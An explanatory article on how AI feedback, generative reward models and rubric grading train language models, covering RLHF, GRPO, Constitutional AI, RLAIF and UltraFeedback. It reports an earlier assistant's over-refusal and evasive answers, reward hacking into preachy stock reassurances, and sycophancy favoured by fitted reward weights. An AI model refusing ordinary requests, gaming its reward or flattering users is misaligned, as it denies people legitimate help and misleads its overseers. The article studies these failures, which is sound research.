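# Generative reward models and rubric grading: how AI feedback moved from harmlessness training to capability training

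## How a language model is trained on rewards

Generative reward models and rubric grading are methods for training one language model on the assessments of another. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict on a response, and a program converts that verdict into a number. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for the verdict. Training makes the assessed model more likely to produce responses that receive high numbers. Both methods are forms of AI feedback, the practice of training a model on model-generated preferences, scores or critiques. AI feedback became known in 2022 as a way to make chat assistants less harmful. By 2026, developers also used it to improve reasoning, coding, research and writing.

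A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and this first and longest round of training fits those probabilities to an enormous collection of documents. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave this mismatch as the reason OpenAI's GPT-3 made up facts, produced toxic text or ignored instructions.

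Post-training is everything developers do after that first round to make the model useful, capable and safe. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one post-training recipe in full. The model first imitates example responses, then learns from comparisons between better and worse responses, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response to a prompt, receives a number called the reward, and changes slightly so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token given all the tokens so far.

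The model usually receives one reward, at the end of its response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalizes this by giving every token a reward of zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. A thousand-token answer therefore gets a single score, and that score doesn't show which sentences earned it.

### Where the reward comes from

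The reward can come from human preferences, from a fixed check or from a judge.

Ouyang and colleagues used human preferences. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for the model to imitate and then ranked other responses, between four and nine at a time, for a set of 33,000 prompts. People are far too slow to score every response during training, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. This network is a preference model, also called a scalar reward model: it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number and no text. For each pair of responses its training minimises

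$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the network's score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. A gap of 0 means even odds and a gap of 1 means about 73%. The absolute level of a score means nothing.

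Reinforcement learning on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred the responses of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. However, the reward only estimates people's opinions, and people disagree. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the preference models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

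Lambert and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the preference model with a small program that gives 10 points for a correct response and nothing for any other. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, for which the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. In their 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. When the method is used for code, the program runs the response against unit tests.

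According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. An automatic check also has to find the answer in the model's output before comparing it with the correct one. When Lambert and colleagues evaluated models on competition problems, a more lenient method of finding the final answer sometimes raised the reported score by up to 10 points.

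Fixed checks run out sooner than one might expect, even within mathematics. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its reasoning model on 26,000 mathematics questions that end in a number, an expression or an equation, and left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. (A proof in a formal language is a different matter, since a proof checker can verify it.)

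Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A good reply begins by telling the family to see a doctor at once, in words a frightened person can follow. Two excellent replies might not share a sentence, so a program can't grade them by matching a reference text. A program that searched for the word "doctor" would reward a reply saying that no doctor is necessary. For HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 separate criteria, according to *Medmarks* (2026). The criteria cover clinical accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction following, and a person or model has to read the reply to judge most of them.

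Long research reports that draw on many documents also lack a reference answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contrasts them with short factual questions that a system answers by searching the web, which do have one. Developers of open research systems still trained mostly on the short questions, and *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that this training does not extend to realistic long reports.

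According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the vast majority of real-world tasks can't be graded with fixed checks. The prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers are consistent with this, since about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Those prompts predate ChatGPT and contained very little code, so the share of tasks that fixed checks can't grade may well be smaller today.

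A judge is a language model that assesses the response directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest version, the judge saw the prompt and the response and gave a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. In other versions, it also had a rubric to grade against. A judge can score anything it can read, but the reward then depends on opinion again, now a model's rather than a person's.

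A judge can also provide rewards indirectly, by labeling the data used to train a preference model. To train the preference model for helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times with the order of the two responses shuffled, averaged the verdicts, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear gap. Like the preference model in RLHF, the resulting model outputs a single number and no text, but its training labels came from a language model instead of people.

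### One step of GRPO

Once there is a number, its origin matters little to the algorithm. Pan and colleagues put human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards into one mathematical framework and found that they differ mainly in what the reward means. The common objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

that is, the average reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *DéjàQ* (2026) states this objective for verifiable rewards and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, state it for rubric rewards. Only $r$ changes.

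A widely used method for pursuing this objective is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. That prediction helps distinguish a response that was better than expected from one that scored well because the question was easy. GRPO removes the extra network and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

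For one prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge scores four replies to the worried parent 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update raises the probability of the two better replies, weighting the best one three times as heavily as the other, and lowers the probability of the two worse ones. Every token in a reply has the same advantage, even the tokens in a bad sentence of a good reply.

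The full quantity that GRPO maximises, averaged over prompts and groups, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Once this ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the rewarded direction, clipping removes any further gain in the objective, which limits how far one lucky group of responses can shift the model.

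Because of the normalisation, scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 produce exactly the same advantages as the four scores above. A judge that overrates every reply by the same amount therefore does no harm. But a difference of a hundredth, which may be noise, counts as much as a difference of a fifth, and the best of four poor replies still gets a positive advantage. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation to remove a bias.

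If all responses in a group get the same score, training has no basis for favoring one over another. This happens with fixed checks on hard problems, where every attempt fails and earns zero. Another variant, DAPO, filters out prompts with no successful responses. A judge that gives partial credit should produce fewer ties.

The last term in the formula penalizes drift from the reference model, which is normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A change to the policy therefore improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

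Training penalizes the policy for changing because the reward is most trustworthy on the kind of text it was built for, and optimizing for the reward pushes the policy toward other kinds. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, then trained a policy against one of the models and scored it with both. The two models roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other model did, so part of the apparent progress was not real.

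Training with fixed checks needs the penalty too. Lambert and colleagues found that with a smaller $\beta$ the policy drifted further and its average score across all their tests usually fell, presumably because a check on arithmetic doesn't stop the model's other skills from getting worse.

Developers can weaken the penalty to let the model change more. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ at 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point in short stages. It was much more careful with rewards from preference models. It used them only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the reward goes up but the work does not get better.

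### Capability and harmlessness

The formula does not specify what the training is for. Capability training is meant to make a model better at tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of *DeepSeek-R1* that learned by reinforcement learning alone, is a clear example. Training with GRPO and fixed checks raised its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

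To collect data for harmlessness training, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and to pick the more harmful of two responses at each turn. The preference model learned to give harmful responses low scores, and the policy trained on those scores learned to refuse politely. Other conversations supplied labels for helpfulness. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both kinds of label could learn both.

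The two kinds of training differ in purpose, but each can affect the abilities or behavior that the other is meant to improve. Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness together made large models better at most standard language tests but made small models worse. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. When Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and checkable instructions, its average score on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

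*DeepSeek-R1* trained a model for both capability and harmlessness in a single run. The training data included mathematics questions, 66,000 helpfulness prompts (such as creative writing and factual questions), and 12,000 harmlessness prompts. One reward model scored responses to the helpfulness prompts and another scored responses to the harmlessness prompts. GRPO updated the model throughout.

AI feedback was first used in this kind of training to make models harmless. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started with assistants that had been trained on human labels to be purely helpful, and used a model's labels to make them harmless as well. Three years later, Gunjal and colleagues also used a model to grade responses and determine the reward, but their aim was to improve answers in medicine and science. If the same grading method now serves both purposes, was AI feedback ever a safety technique,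 and is it still one?

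## Harmlessness labels written by a model: Constitutional AI

Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* on 15 December 2022. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and had a language model apply them to hundreds of thousands of responses instead of using human labels for harm. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the paper with the term RLAIF and calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of model-generated data in RLHF.

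Bai and colleagues were partly trying to fix their earlier assistant, which they had trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. It refused too much. When a user asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied that it couldn't respond. After one objectionable question, it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. It had learned to do this because crowdworkers rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. The researchers wanted the new assistant to still decline harmful requests, but explain why.

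### Critique and revision

Training has a supervised stage, in which the model imitates corrected answers, and then a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage starts from an assistant trained only to be helpful, which tends to go along with whatever a user wants. In one example from *Constitutional AI*, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then adds a fixed instruction to the conversation that tells the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its last response. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second instruction tells it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the model advises the user against hacking the wifi.

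Each such pair of instructions is one principle, and the researchers wrote 16 for this stage. Many are near-duplicates about harm in general, while others cover specific problems such as sexism, help with crimes or content unsuitable for young children. The program draws a principle at random and has the model use it to criticise and revise its response. It then repeats the process on the revised version with a newly drawn principle, for four revisions in total. The model sometimes wrote a revision where a critique belonged, so the researchers added worked examples of both to the prompt.

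Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to provoke Anthropic's models, and a language model wrote another 140,335 similar ones. The combined 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 revised responses. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate these revisions. They left the critiques out of the training examples, so the model learned to give the corrected answer straight away. To preserve its helpfulness, they also trained it on two of the helpful assistant's responses to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

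This stage mainly prepares the model for the next one, reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model produces, and a model that nearly always complies with harmful requests produces few good refusals.

The researchers found that the model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm anyway. In one example about shoplifting, the second critique says the answer is perfect, the third calls for a stronger condemnation, and the fourth says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user had not mentioned children. Large models did almost as well when they revised their answers without writing a critique first, and only smaller models clearly benefited from the critiques. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning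 more transparent.

Preference models trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

### From two letters to a reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a new set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's input ends with "The answer is:".

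In the basic version of the method, the feedback model is an ordinary pretrained language model and doesn't have to write anything. A program reads off the probabilities it assigns to "(A)" and to "(B)" as continuations of the text, and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$p=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

If the feedback model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.6 and "(B)" a probability of 0.2, then $p$ is 0.75. This soft label preserves the feedback model's uncertainty, whereas a hard label would record only that A had the higher probability.

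From here on the procedure is that of RLHF. If the preference model scores the two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, its loss for a soft label is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

When $p$ is 1, the second term vanishes, leaving the usual loss for human comparisons. When $p$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 for a label of 0.5 and about 1.1 for a label of 0.75. With a hard label, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it further.

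Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave a 75% probability were right about 75% of the time.

A single preference model was trained on labels from both a model and people. The feedback model labeled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, one for each harmful prompt, and people had already labeled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, so about 57% of the labels came from a model. For reinforcement learning, the researchers reused the prompts from the first stage and added 491,142 harmful and 474,300 ordinary model-written prompts.

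In a second version of the method, the feedback model reasoned before choosing an answer. The researchers used the helpful assistant because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model, and they prompted it with "Let's think step-by-step". Lambert notes that feedback models now more commonly write out their reasoning before selecting an answer.

Reasoning pushed almost every label too close to 0 or 1, because once the feedback model has written several sentences in favour of response A, it assigns nearly all the probability to "(A)". A label of 0.99 trains the preference model to score one response 4.6 higher than the other. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses.

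Constitutional AI addressed this by clamping the labels, replacing every probability above 60% with 60% and every probability below 40% with 40%. This limited the target gap between two responses' scores to about 0.41. Clamping at 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the tighter limits helped more. The fix is crude because a narrow win and an overwhelming one now receive the same label, but the reasoning had already destroyed most of the information about how close the decision was.

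### Whether a model can recognise harm

The method depends on the feedback model's judgment, so the researchers tested that first. Anthropic's researchers had already written 221 comparisons between two responses and ranked the responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By then, models picked the better response in well over 90% of them. *Constitutional AI* added 217 harder comparisons, mostly about subtle kinds of harm, including cases where the right choice was a harmless and helpful reply rather than an evasive one.

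On the combined 438 questions, the researchers compared language models that chose between (A) and (B) with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Accuracy rose with model size. Reasoning before answering made the larger language models considerably more accurate, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped a little more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, language models that reasoned were close to the preference models in accuracy, and the researchers expected still larger ones to be competitive.

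Anthropic's researchers chose the right answers, so the test measures agreement with them. That is arguably what a developer wants from a feedback model, but it is weak evidence that other people would make the same judgments. Another test used 254 conversations that two crowdworkers had both rated at one extreme or the other for harmfulness, so the cases were clear-cut. Reasoning and worked examples made the models much more accurate on this test too.

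Although labels produced with reasoning were more accurate, the assistant trained on them was only slightly more harmless than the one trained on labels produced without reasoning, and it was slightly less helpful.

Later work suggests that whether a model recognises harm depends on how it is asked. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) suppressed the internal activity that makes models refuse in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and revised them. The two models built on Meta's Llama became much less harmful. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques contained suggestions for improving the harmful answer. One of the Llama models often spotted the problem but added a warning instead of removing the dangerous content.

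Yet all four still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. After the intervention, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether an act was wrong, but it could still classify harmful situations from a list of options. If this holds more widely, choosing between (A) and (B) in the second stage is easier than writing the open-ended critique in the first. The evidence is limited, though, because the intervention also damaged Qwen2.5's performance on unrelated tests, including mathematics.

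### What crowdworkers preferred

Anthropic evaluated the finished assistants by having crowdworkers hold conversations with them. At each turn, two models responded and the worker chose the better response. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models, and converted them into Elo scores. As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The larger it is, the more often workers should prefer the higher-rated model's response.

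After the supervised stage alone, the assistant was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning with AI labels, the assistants were significantly more harmless than all three, without a great loss of helpfulness, and almost never gave evasive answers. On the question about careers for women, the new assistant named a range of fields and suggested looking for work with equal opportunities.

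Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo on *Constitutional AI* says the method produces an assistant that is both more helpful and more harmless than one trained with standard RLHF. The paper makes the more careful claim that the models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

The comparison with human labels somewhat favors the AI labels. For the final evaluation, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The people whose labels trained the older kind of assistant had not received that instruction. But several of the feedback model's principles called for responses that were thoughtful, friendly or not too preachy, so the AI-trained assistant had a target closer to what the final judges were looking for.

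The researchers changed both who did the labelling and what the labellers were told, and they did not train a model on new human labels collected under the new instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do, but much stronger evidence that a developer can train an assistant people prefer without human harm labels.

The researchers also measured harmfulness without asking anyone to choose between two assistants, and found the same direction of change during training. They trained a model to predict the score from 0 to 4 that crowdworkers would give a whole conversation for harmfulness, then applied it to responses to 64 new prompts. The helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training, while the assistants trained for harmlessness became less harmful, whether people or a model had written the labels.

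### Harsh and formulaic answers

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the assistants got worse in ways the reward did not reflect. They responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one of these models correctly called the idea false and harmful, but then assured the questioner that "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

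This was an early case of reward hacking against AI feedback. The researchers called it "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The wording of the principles probably explains what happened. Many of them favor the more ethical, polite, respectful or friendly response, so adding a sentence of reassurance or a firmer condemnation can decide the comparison whether or not it belongs in the answer.

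A model's labels may also be more likely than people's to favour stock phrases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. When human labellers disagree about stock phrases, their preferences partly cancel out. But a feedback model with a slight bias towards them will repeat it across thousands of labels, and the preference model will learn to reward those phrases.

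Besides using soft and clamped labels, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction. The final list contains three that warn against sounding preachy, accusatory or condescending. Drawing from 16 principles instead of using the same one for every label also made the preference model's scores more robust. The evidence for the rewriting is thin, since the researchers judged it by reading samples and didn't report how often the bad answers occurred. But it was easy to try, whereas a similar correction with human feedback would have required new instructions to crowdworkers and a new round of labelling.

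In a small replication, the model became formulaic in a different way, repeatedly wishing the user a great day. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the feedback model and only 5,000 comparisons for training. It replaced the preference model and reinforcement learning with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score on a conversation test also fell by 9.8%, with most of the loss in the second turn.

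Zhang traced the repeated goodbyes to the supervised stage, where many of the revised answers ended in strings of emojis. The model learned the repetition by imitation, not through reward hacking. Zhang concludes that small models may be too weak to improve themselves in this way. That could be right, but Zhang trained on the revised answers without cleaning them and had no counterpart to Anthropic's 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, and both may explain part of the lost quality.

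Anthropic is still concerned about preachy answers, and its evaluators track "wet blanket" responses, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, these were slightly more common than in the previous Sonnet model, though most other measures of alignment improved. The card doesn't attribute the change to AI feedback.

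### The principles

Anthropic's researchers said they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group should redevelop them. They also found that the number of principles didn't significantly affect how harmless the revised answers were. A longer list mostly made the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning by giving it more answers to choose from.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on a single general principle. The largest models became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power, although the principle did not list such motives. This result suggests that much of the feedback model's knowledge of harm comes from pretraining, and that the principle mostly determines which part of that knowledge is used. More detailed constitutions still gave finer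 control over particular kinds of harm.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft a constitution and trained a new model on it. This constitution agreed with Anthropic's own in some areas and differed in others.

The principles in the 2022 paper were for research, and Anthropic never used that set for its product, Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. Anthropic expects a model that understands these reasons to better handle situations that no rule covers. Claude uses the document to write training data, including rankings of possible responses. Crowdworkers also still select preferred responses for Anthropic.

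### Motives and scope

*Constitutional AI* lists four motives. The first is to "scale supervision", which means using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently, so that a small amount of careful human oversight covers more. The researchers expected to need such methods as models reached or exceeded human ability at more tasks. They said the supervising model would have to become more capable along with the model it supervises and stay aligned with what people intend. They also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

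The second motive was to get rid of evasive answers and so reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The third was to make the training goals transparent by stating them in a page of principles, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. The fourth was speed, because developers who change their minds about what they want can edit a principle instead of collecting new human labels. Cost has since become a large part of the appeal. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026, and the price of one from a frontier model at less than a cent.

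Only the harmlessness labels came from a model. People labelled all the helpfulness comparisons, including those used to train the helpful assistant that the process starts with. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples and many of the prompts. According to a footnote, the researchers could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but they left out human labels for harmlessness because their goal was to demonstrate that the technique works.

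Even the AI labels covered more than harmlessness. Three of the 16 principles for the feedback model also mention helpfulness, and under the first, the model chooses the most helpful, honest and harmless response. Two others are about which response answers the user in a more friendly or thoughtful way, and do not mention harm. However, the feedback model applied all 16 principles only to responses to harmful prompts.

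The researchers called their methods "very general" and expected that developers could use them to change a model's writing style, tone or personality, or to label dozens of kinds of behaviour and study how these interact. They acknowledged that the same methods would make it easier to train harmful systems and to deploy models that people had not thoroughly tested. The policy memo repeats the warning about misuse but recommends the method to policymakers as "a scalable safety measure".

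The researchers expected that a model could learn to be helpful and follow instructions without human feedback, starting from a pretrained model and extensive prompting. They left this to future work, and other groups took it up within a year.

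## AI labels for helpfulness and graded safety rules, 2023–2024

*Constitutional AI* left open how a model's labels compare with people's when the rest of the training stays the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) made that comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. The first two had little to do with harm. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using AI feedback for safety but split each judgment into much smaller questions.

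### Human and AI labels side by side

For each task, Lee and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had compared. They trained one preference model on the human choices and another on choices that the language model PaLM 2 Large made between the same responses, then trained a policy against each. The preference models and policies started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

The AI labels were soft, as in *Constitutional AI*. Models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and averaged the results.

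Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels over those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they chose the AI-labelled one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for conversation. On the third task, they judged 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the starting model.

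So AI labels did better than human labels only on harmlessness, the purpose Anthropic had introduced them for. On the other tasks their advantage was cost, which the researchers estimated at less than a tenth that of human labelling.

Policies that tie in evaluators' preferences can also make different mistakes. The researchers read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but 70 examples are too few to detect a modest one. Both policies also wrote longer responses than the starting model, which may have swayed the evaluators, though both still beat it after a correction for length.

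At best, the AI labels matched the human choice in 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. The researchers compared the 78% with an estimate that people labelling summaries agree with one another 73–77% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers had kept only summary pairs for which the human labeller was confident.

Agreement with human judgments of summaries fell to 63% when the labeller was PaLM 2 XS, which was no larger than the policy being trained. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained on those labels to the starting model 68% of the time.

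### Scores straight from the judge

A preference model's scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from the responses the preference model learned from. Developers can periodically train a new preference model, but this takes time.

In the version of their paper published at a 2024 conference, Lee and colleagues tried leaving the preference model out. Their method, direct-RLAIF, has a judge rate every response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, a program weights each one by its probability:

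$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of deserving a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. The score is the weighted average, 7.1. A program then rescales the score to between −1 and 1, which would give about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear. The weighted average can distinguish two summaries that would both get a 7.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy whose preference model was trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels 60% of the time. The two policies differed only in how the judge's judgments became a reward, so this is fairly good evidence that training a preference model loses some of the information in those judgments. The researchers suggested that the fresher scores also helped.

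For helpful conversation, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time, so the model had improved by training on its own ratings.

Direct scoring makes a large judge less practical, because the judge has to run on every response that the policy writes in training. A model that labels data for a preference model runs only once for each pair and order, so it can be larger. Lee and colleagues therefore used the smallest PaLM 2 for direct scoring. They also advised against relying on AI labels in medicine, law and employment, where they thought the preferences of trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

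### UltraFeedback

In 2023, most developers of open models lacked the preference data that large companies had. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used ratings from GPT-4 to supply such data. They argued that earlier AI feedback, including Anthropic's and Google's, covered too few kinds of task to improve a model generally.

UltraFeedback collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families. If every good response had come from GPT-4, a preference model could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style instead of quality.

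GPT-4 then rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant for each criterion. It rated all four responses to an instruction together, so that it would apply the same standard to them, and wrote a reason for each score. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response with suggestions for improvement. In all, GPT-4 produced more than a million pieces of feedback on 255,864 responses.

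Harmlessness was not among the four qualities, although truthfulness and honesty matter for safety. The purpose was to make open chat models better in general. The researchers trained a preference model on the ratings, then used it to pick the best of several responses from a chat model and to train that chat model by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the chat model.

On four sets of human comparisons, a preference model trained only on the average of GPT-4's four ratings predicted the human choice 66.8% of the time, well ahead of earlier open preference models. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%, so GPT-4's labels did not make human data redundant.

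Replacing the four ratings with a single overall rating lowered average accuracy slightly, to 69.9%, and accuracy on one of the four sets from 65.2% to 62.0%. This suggests that splitting a judgment into parts helps, but some of the gain may come from seeing the alternatives, because GPT-4 gave the four separate ratings with all the responses in view and the overall ratings one response at a time.

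Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, split the judgment further by training a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness, on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained with a single preference model. Williams combined the scores in several ways, including a weighted sum and the lowest score, and found no clear difference in the results.

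Williams fitted the weights in the weighted sum to human choices. Sycophancy, or flattering the user, was the only principle whose weight had the wrong sign. People had tended to choose the more sycophantic response, so the fitted formula rewarded it. A developer can see and change such a weight when the scores are separate, but the same bias would be hard to find in a single preference model.

### Refusals as yes-or-no questions

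General principles were a problem for OpenAI because they leave too many decisions to the feedback model. If the principle is only to prefer the less harmful response, the model has to decide what counts as harmful, whether a response should refuse and in what tone. Human labellers also use their own judgment when instructions are vague. In one OpenAI experiment, some favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is of no use to someone in another country.

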